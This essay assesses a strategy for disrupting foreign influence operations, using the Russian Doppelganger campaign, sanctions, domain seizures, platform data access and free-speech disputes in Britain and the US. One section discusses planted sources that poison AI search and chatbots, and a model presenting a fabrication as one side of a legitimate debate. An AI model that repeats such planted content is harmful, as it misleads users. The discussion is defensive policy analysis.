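Miller mentions Doppelganger only once in the essay, as an operation that learned to hide better. Matching its activities to his eight links therefore applies his method but is not his own analysis. Most of the detail comes from the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), in which an FBI agent made the case for seizing 32 web domains. The agent had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

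People outside the United States acquired assets for the operation by leasing most of its domains from American companies. Alaphilippe (2024) describes evidence from the investigative group Qurium that European firms and individuals also set up servers and rented out internet addresses that hid the operation's Russian origin. The operators created false identities by copying the websites of The Washington Post, Fox News and other outlets, and by putting real journalists' names and photographs on invented articles. Other links on the fake pages led to the genuine sites. A related Russian organisation, ANO Dialog, created new outlets that posed as independent media.

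The coordination is unusually well documented. Ilya Gambashidze, who founded the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company involved, took notes on at least 20 meetings with Russia's Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. They show Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official, commenting on proposed themes. The notes contain less about how the group gathered information. At one meeting it agreed that Germans were "more dependent than the French" and chose to concentrate on them, but this judgement is not evidence that it had done any research.

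The fake sites' home pages were blank or showed an error, so readers could normally reach the sites only through an article's full address. Fake American personas posted those addresses in comments, and the operators bought adverts to spread them further. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found more than 160 Facebook pages carrying over 600 pieces of sponsored content in the months after February 2023. The articles' message was that supporting Ukraine wasted lives and money.

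The last two links, longevity and learning, are visible mainly in how the operators reacted to pressure. The EU sanctioned seven people and five organisations in July 2023. In March 2024 the United States sanctioned Gambashidze, a colleague and their two companies. Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024), writing for EU DisinfoLab that May, found that these and other measures had produced "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". The operators got round the sanctions, concealed themselves better and produced even more web addresses and adverts.

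The American sanctions did provide a legal basis for the domain seizures in September 2024. Leasing a domain from an American company on behalf of a sanctioned person broke sanctions law, and sending money into the country to pay for it counted as money laundering, which allowed the government to seize the domain. The copied newspaper logos provided a second ground, trafficking in counterfeit goods. Neither ground depended on whether the articles were true. The seizures are the best support for Miller's claim that examining an operation's money and infrastructure reveals ways to respond that can't be found by examining its lies.

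The campaign continued after the seizures. Two months later, the German research centre CeMAS published *To be continued* (2024), which describes the campaign's form in Germany at the time and finds that it had been contained only to a limited extent. The effect of the seizures is hard to judge from this, since the campaign might have grown faster without them. Weak enforcement of sanctions may also have helped it continue. Nazari and Sarvela (2026), in *DISRUPT Toolkit White Paper*, report that most of the EU states they surveyed have laws for enforcing sanctions but no comprehensive system for enforcing or monitoring them online.

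### Is influence harder to achieve than to stop?

D-RAIL rests on the premise that influence is "harder to have than to stop", whereas in 2018 Miller thought that attackers had the advantage. Both can be true, because in 2018 he was comparing making a false claim with rebutting it. In D-RAIL he compares disrupting an operation with reliably changing how an audience behaves, which requires assets, identities, planning and attention. Defenders might therefore do better by closing the accounts that spread lies than by answering every lie.

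Miller has still changed his mind about which comparison matters, and he doesn't explain the change in the essay. He ends by hoping that defence "will draw ahead of offence", so he evidently doesn't think it has yet.

Miller's premise that influence is difficult has some support. *From Panic to Policy* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports no consensus among researchers on how effective foreign propaganda is. That could mean influence is difficult, or only that it is difficult to measure. Miller gives no figures for the other half of his premise, that stopping an operation costs a fraction of running one.

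The premise also creates a problem for the strategy, because if influence is hard to achieve, many operations will fail on their own and defenders will waste money disrupting them. To avoid this, defenders would need to pick out the few that are succeeding by measuring their effect on audiences, which Miller thinks is the most uncertain part of the monitoring.

### Finding out who is responsible

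D-RAIL assumes that defenders can find out who runs an operation. Consistent with what he told Dhara about the limits of data science, Miller says in the essay that analysing online content is rarely enough to do this. He wants more journalists and open-source investigators to help, and more data from platforms, though he expects that even these will rarely show conclusively who is responsible.

Doppelganger shows how good the evidence can be when a government investigates. The FBI used search warrants and other legal powers that no think tank has. The EU did not need that evidence to name the same companies more than a year earlier. But Miguel and colleagues credit the toughest measures to reports by VIGINUM, a state agency, and Meta, which has privileged access to data from its own platform. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026), from a NATO-accredited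 research centre in Riga, tests a framework for weighing technical and behavioural evidence. The framework could make analysts' judgements more consistent, but it can't give them access to evidence such as a contractor's notebooks.

Some countermeasures work without identifying who is behind an operation. Le Monde recovered the domain lemonde.ltd through an international procedure for disputes over web addresses. It had to show that somebody was abusing its name, but not that the Kremlin was behind it. Miguel and colleagues consider working with domain registries the most effective answer to impersonation.

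Operations that impersonate no one are a harder case. Nazari and Sarvela warn that supporters of a genuine cause also post in unison, and that operations increasingly recruit real users, so coordination alone doesn't prove that a campaign is an influence operation.

### Does disruption cost the attacker more?

Miller wants responses that burden an operation more than they burden the people carrying them out, and he relies on EU DisinfoLab's work to measure this. Since nobody had ended the Doppelganger campaign, Miguel and colleagues judged the responses by more modest results. Awareness of the campaign was high, at least among analysts, and investigators had identified those responsible. The responses had temporarily reduced the operators' capabilities and prompted others to act, but they had not deterred anyone. Each exposure also used up small organisations' money and staff time and could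 put researchers at risk, while the operators seemed well funded. PGI, a company that investigates online threats, points out that hostile operators also deliberately try to burden investigators, and uses Doppelganger as its example.

Miguel Serrano and Sessa later turned this exercise into a general framework, which links five kinds of response to the effects each can have. A defender who wants to hurt an operation financially would choose legal action or measures against its infrastructure. Deterrence would require both, and broad engagement by authorities, potential targets and the public.

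The framework helps people choose a response, but it can't yet show which side spends more. It records whether a kind of response has an effect, but not how large the effect is or what the work costs either side. Its ratings also come from one campaign. It lists a change in the attackers' tactics as an effect, but such a change could mean either that they lost time or that they found a better method.

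A favourable cost ratio might not be enough either. Suppose a takedown costs a charity €1,000 and a Russian contractor €3,000. If the contractor has ten times the charity's budget, it can still carry on longer.

NATO StratCom COE's *Counter-FIMI* finds that evidence for most countermeasures remains limited, apart from fact-checking and media literacy, the remedies Miller wants people to rely on less. The difference in evidence may partly reflect what is easy to study, since researchers can show a fact-check to volunteers but can't run a controlled trial of sanctions on the Kremlin. Still, defenders who follow D-RAIL would move money from methods with some evidence behind them to methods with much less, so they badly need the database of evaluated responses that Miller proposes.

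### Has anyone adopted it?

No organisation appears to be running D-RAIL as Miller wrote it, but the strategy has influenced at least one practical project. Alliance4Europe, a civil society group, consulted more than 180 people to produce its DISRUPT toolkit. Nazari and Sarvela, who work for the group, credit D-RAIL as one of the works they built on, but call it and a similar model "largely conceptual". Their toolkit provides step-by-step procedures for six kinds of case, including deepfakes and sanctions evasion, adapted to the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, Poland and Romania. Alliance4Europe (2026) has since published a separate Polish edition. The toolkit also includes TRANSCRIPT, a shared platform for recording hostile actors' assets and the steps people have taken against them. This platform would combine much of Miller's two databases.

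Nazari and Sarvela also fill a gap Miller left. They argue that European states already have most of the necessary capabilities but use them too late, because several bodies assess the same warning separately and none is sure who should act. Their procedures therefore specify whom to contact and when. The network behind the toolkit has worked on more than 100 cases in two years and reports many successful disruptions. If it also publishes its failures and what each attempt cost, it could begin to test whether Miller's premise is right.

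## What does he ask of platforms, AI companies and the public, and can it be squared with free speech?

Miller wants platforms to share their data and check who pays them, and AI companies to guard against planted sources. He asks less of the public than he once did. He thinks these demands are compatible with free speech because they target particular operations and leave ordinary argument alone. This argument is convincing when an operation breaks the law or lies about who runs it, but much less so when it does neither. Britain's experience also suggests that a unit with a narrow official purpose can end up collecting the opinions of the government's critics.

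### What platforms owe researchers

In the D-RAIL essay, Miller writes that nothing matters more to an effective response than having enough information about the operation. Platforms hold much of it, such as payment details and login records that link accounts which look separate to outsiders. He wants them to share it, whether voluntarily or by law. He also asks advertising platforms and payment companies to stop operations from buying adverts, and platforms to stop paying people whose content breaks their rules.

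The law he has in mind is the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a searchable public archive of their adverts, showing who paid for each one, and to let qualified researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its advert archive and the obstacles it put in researchers' way. Since October 2025, researchers studying risks such as threats to elections can also request internal data, but a national regulator must approve them first. That process suits a long study better than an attempt to trace a campaign that is still under way.

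Researchers without official access often scrape (automatically collect) public posts, and platforms can sue them for it. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research that criticised the platform, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal judge dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp’s lawsuit against nonprofit researchers*. The institute, which supported the researchers, argued that companies should not use contract claims to punish criticism. The principle of free speech supports this demand of Miller's, since researchers need data to criticise a platform.

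Better evidence doesn't guarantee that a platform will act. Alliance4Europe's *Sanctioned but Thriving*, written with the fact-checking group Science Feedback, follows up five reports from 2024 that showed Meta, Google, TikTok, Telegram and X where EU-sanctioned propagandists were active on their services. Only TikTok had removed the content, even though the EU had already decided who the offenders were. Miller's strategy depends heavily on companies responding to such reports.

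### What AI companies should do about planted sources

In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine argue that protecting Britain's information environment now means securing AI systems as well as the rest of the internet. They recommend that government, AI companies and civil society strengthen the country's "epistemic security", the protection of the sources and processes through which a society comes to know things. Miller considers this part of national security. He says conventional fact-checking misses the problem because it examines the claims in an answer, not the sources the model retrieved.

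According to the blog flyingpenguin, the report calls for "black-lists" and argues that platform regulation should extend to large language models. AI companies would therefore have to judge websites before their models rely on them. The blog complains that Will Perrin, who helped devise the duty of care behind Britain's Online Safety Act, funded the work. Readers should know about his interest, but it doesn't make the recommendations wrong.

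The law seems to have a gap. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* describes AI search as a blind spot between the Digital Services Act, which focuses on what users post, and the EU's AI Act, which focuses on safety before a system's release. A planted article fits neither focus well, because it can appear on an ordinary website months after the model's release.

It is less clear that a blacklist would close the gap. The Global Disinformation Index suggests a regularly updated list, limited to sites that investigators have attributed to hostile states. But in its small trial, blocking such sites hardly changed how often Claude agreed with the false or contested claims. The Index also accepts that a model may cite a sanctioned site if it identifies the source and gives the necessary context. This seems better for free speech than blocking, because someone who has heard the story about human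 meat can then find out where it came from.

Giving context requires good judgement from the model, though. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nilsson-Julien that the company programmed Claude to present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. That approach is sensible for a question about tax policy, but when a story is invented, it can produce the failure Miller measured, in which the model presents a fabrication as one side of a legitimate debate.

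Restrictions inside a model can also affect people in countries other than the one whose government wanted them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies for *An Export We Don’t Want*. It found that restrictive laws in one country were linked with harm to people's rights elsewhere. It could not say why, but thought carelessness might explain many of the effects. A British blacklist built into a model used worldwide might cause the same problem. Companies could limit the risk by applying each list only where the law requires it and publishing its contents.

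### From teaching the public to supporting trusted institutions

In 2018 Miller called teaching people to protect themselves "perhaps, the only true solution". He believed then that attackers had the advantage and the law couldn't reach them, which left only the audience to change. By 2024 he had turned to disrupting the operations themselves, and he described digital literacy and fact-checking as essential but not enough. D-RAIL still includes steps for the public, such as protecting their privacy so that operations learn less about them, and joining boycotts that cut an operation's income.

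In *Disinformation in practice*, Grégoire Darcy and Sacha Altay (2026) report a survey of 106 people who do this work in France, from the military, government, regulators, civil society and the media. They also blamed the supply of disinformation, including platforms and the structures that amplify content, more than public demand for it. Nearly all expected the threat to grow, and only 13% believed that institutions would be able to contain it. However, few of them engage directly with research, so the survey is better evidence of professional opinion than of what causes disinformation to spread. Their view also doesn't quite match Miller's, because a practitioner who blames amplification would want to change how platforms work for everybody, which is the kind of broad measure D-RAIL tries to avoid.

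Miller has also studied two institutions that offer some protection without retraining the public, one of which is Wikipedia. He admired its defences against vandalism, but the headline of his New Statesman article raised the question of whether it could fight off "a proper attack". The 2022 report *Information Warfare and Wikipedia*, on which he worked, looked at accounts that Wikipedia had banned after they edited pages about the war in Ukraine. Such research can show how manipulators behave, but not how many went undetected, because it starts with accounts that Wikipedia caught.

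Wikipedia's editors can delete a badly sourced sentence without establishing who wrote it, so unlike most defenders, they don't have to prove that a state was involved. The sourcing rule also applies equally to a Russian officer and a sincere amateur. But it works because Wikipedia is an encyclopedia, with one article on each subject and an agreed standard for what belongs there. A social network that demanded a reliable source for every opinion would no longer be a place for ordinary conversation.

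The other institution is the BBC. For *Global Signals*, which Miller launched with the BBC World Service in October 2026, he and CASM Technology analysed more than 100,000 posts from known disinformation accounts and more than 54,000 that mentioned the BBC. The posts came from eleven platforms and from Russian and Arabic sources. According to Miller's website, the research found that the BBC protects the quality of information by directing people's attention, shaping how they interpret events and acting as a trusted authority.

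The Russian attempts to impersonate the BBC support the last of these findings, since a forger gains little by copying a brand that nobody trusts. Posts are weaker evidence that the BBC changes how people interpret events, because they show what circulated but not what readers took from it. The World Service also has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The Coalition for Global Prosperity's *War of Words* puts the World Service's budget at £350 million and Russia and China's spending on expanding their media abroad at up to £8 billion. When the BBC stopped broadcasting on radio in Lebanon, the Russian outlet Sputnik took over its frequency within months.

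Miller's co-authors Perry and Devine, with Azzurra Moores, make a related case in an August 2026 report for Demos. Among other things, they want the next government to revive trusted news and local information. This would help fill the data voids that mislead chatbots, which can't repeat reliable reports that nobody has written, and it would do so without restricting anyone's speech. But it is expensive, and no newsroom can cover every village a propagandist might lie about.

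### How D-RAIL tries to protect speech

Miller offers principles rather than a full ethical framework, which he says would take at least another essay's length. Defenders should affect as few ordinary people as possible, so they should prefer a response aimed at one campaign to a general one. They should act only against severe harm and in proportion to it. Where they can, they should work outside the information space, for example through the courts. They should not use deception, since democracies have the most to lose if people stop trusting what they read. They must also respect other democratic values, including freedom of speech and assembly, consumer rights and data protection.

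He argues that narrow responses "can often avoid becoming entangled" in disputes about balancing free speech against removing harmful content. The seizure of Doppelganger's domains is a good example. Its legal grounds, such as breach of sanctions, did not depend on the opinions in the articles, so Americans remained free to publish the same arguments against aid to Ukraine.

Some sanctions do restrict speech. ISD's *Holding the line* describes blocking the websites of Kremlin-affiliated state media as central to the EU's measures, with national governments responsible for making internet providers do it. The blocks cut Europeans off from an outlet's accurate articles as well as its false ones. Democracies disagree about whether that is acceptable. The EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT France in 2022. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that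 made people ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Miller's principles don't settle which approach is right, and a measure aimed at a single operation can still restrict what millions of people can read.

Proportionality is also hard to apply, because defenders need to know roughly how much harm the operation is doing, and that is what they are least able to measure. They would probably have to go by something easier to establish, such as how serious the lawbreaking is or how many people saw the material.

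### Who decides what is illicit?

Miller describes illicit influence operations as "orchestrated, professional, sometimes covert" and mostly the work of geopolitical adversaries. Election campaigns and charities are also orchestrated and professional, and some disclose little about their donors. His description therefore relies on the word "illicit" to distinguish these operations from legitimate campaigns, but he doesn't define it.

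He has also given up truth as a test, so speakers lose the defence that what they posted was accurate. Americans had a version of this argument in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security planned a Disinformation Governance Board. According to Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, the board's remit would have included "malinformation", which the magazine mocked as "inconveniently shared truths". The government abandoned the board after protests. Its intended head, Nina Jankowicz, later sued Fox News for defamation, and a judge dismissed the claim, remarking that the board's objective could fairly be called a form of censorship. The judge was deciding whether Fox had defamed her, not whether the board would have been lawful, but his remark shows that the board's political opponents were not the only people who could see it that way.

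Miller could answer much of this by tying "illicit" to the law. Britain's National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference, which requires a link to a foreign power and conduct such as coercion or misrepresentation. Kanishka Narayan, a minister, told MPs that the regulator Ofcom handles the online side of the offence under the Online Safety Act, overseen by his department, while the Home Office handles the rest. An official added that Ofcom is independent, according to the UK Parliament transcript. A legal test would give people something to appeal against, but it would leave out the domestic operations that make up much of what Miller calls information warfare.

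Proving that an operation is foreign-linked doesn't settle how to treat the real people who share its message. Many of the South Africans in CASM's hashtag study were probably sincere, and a platform that removed their whole group would have silenced them along with any fake accounts. Miller's idea of telling co-opted influencers and journalists whose interests they are serving is milder, because it lets them decide whether to stop. If defenders also tell the public, they need to be right, because calling a sincere person a tool of the Kremlin can do lasting damage.

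### What happened in Britain

The best test of these safeguards in Miller's own country is the dispute over the units that monitored disinformation during the pandemic. The campaign group Big Brother Watch concludes in *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023) that the units carried out mass political monitoring. The report draws on scores of freedom of information requests and on files that dozens of public figures obtained about themselves. According to the Law Gazette, the units flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge. A whistleblower from the 77th Brigade said that soldiers had studied what British people thought of the government's handling of the pandemic, despite senior generals' denials. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that the government was refusing to let it oversee the Counter Disinformation Unit.

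Ministers denied that the unit targeted critics. In a House of Lords exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Counter Disinformation Unit Debate* (2023), the minister said that the unit did not monitor individuals or political debate, or refer posts by politicians or journalists to social media companies. The department conceded in a written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, that the material the unit reviewed might incidentally include names and social media handles. Big Brother Watch replied in *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) that the unit's own reports showed it going beyond its official description.

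Both sides may be partly right. A unit that searches for a "narrative", such as opposition to lockdowns, will collect posts by people who hold that opinion, even if the unit has no interest in them as individuals. Keeping someone's post on file is not the same as asking for its deletion, and Lord Sumption remained a prominent critic of lockdowns. But people who learn that the government keeps such files may become more careful about what they say.

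Outside scrutiny had mixed results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, looked into the unit after a report in the Telegraph and decided not to pursue the case. Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* reports that the government flagged speech to platforms 95% less often after the group published its investigation. Some of that fall might have happened anyway as the pandemic receded.

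Miller can fairly say this episode supports him, because the units were watching for bad information about a subject rather than dismantling a particular operation. But his vocabulary would not have prevented it. By February 2024 the unit had become the National Security Online Information Team, and in Parallel Parliament's *Combating Disinformation* (2024) the minister Viscount Camrose described its function as analysing attempts to manipulate the information environment artificially, which is close to how Miller would put it. The army had formed the 77th Brigade to act against hostile powers, which was already a suitably narrow purpose. D-RAIL has no equivalent of the independent oversight the parliamentary committee was asking for.

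### The American case against researchers

In the United States, critics accused researchers themselves of censorship. In May 2023 the campaign group America First Legal sued the people behind two academic projects on false claims about elections and vaccines, on behalf of the publisher Jim Hoft and the activist Jill Hines. It alleged that the projects were really operations to surveil and censor conservatives. DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4 we beat Stephen Miller in court*, reports that Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. She is hardly neutral, since she helped lead both projects and was a defendant, but she quotes the judge agreeing that the evidence-gathering stage had confirmed that the lawsuit's claims had no factual basis.

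This judge was not predisposed to favour the researchers. According to Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, he wrote in July 2023 that the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies arguably involved the worst attack on free speech in American history. He restricted those contacts, but the Supreme Court overturned his order in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether officials had put unlawful pressure on the platforms. Concern about such pressure remains reasonable, since a company may not feel free to refuse a request from the government that regulates it.

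The website also argues that the lawsuit silenced researchers, so the people complaining of censorship were themselves censoring others. This is a practical problem for Miller, whose strategy depends on researchers, platforms and governments sharing evidence. In America such cooperation led to three years of litigation, even though the claims failed. The French practitioners also said that fear of being accused of censorship was one of the things holding them back. Publishing every government request to a platform would help both sides, because honest researchers could point to the record and critics could see what officials had asked for.

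### Do advertising blacklists burden lawful speech?

Miller cites the Global Disinformation Index and NewsGuard as organisations that discourage advertisers from funding deceptive sites. Advertisers are entitled to avoid websites they dislike, and a publisher that loses their money can still publish. But if many advertisers follow the same list, a low rating can seriously damage a lawful publication that has never been part of an influence operation.

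In 2022 the Index named Reason and the New York Post among the ten American news sites with the highest risk of disinformation. Its assessment of Reason was based partly on a lack of information about matters such as corrections and fact-checking. That is a fair criticism of a magazine, but it doesn't show that the magazine deceives anyone, let alone that it works for a hostile state. A list like this is the kind of general response to content that D-RAIL was meant to replace.

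It also works badly against the operations that worry Miller most. Burim, the Kosovan clickbait merchant, depended on advertising, so he would have lost income if advertisers had avoided his sites. Doppelganger bought adverts and had Kremlin backing, so losing advertising income would hardly have mattered. The Index's 2026 proposal for AI companies, limited to sites that investigators have attributed to hostile states, fits Miller's principles much better. If advertisers used a list that narrow, magazines like Reason would have little to fear from it.
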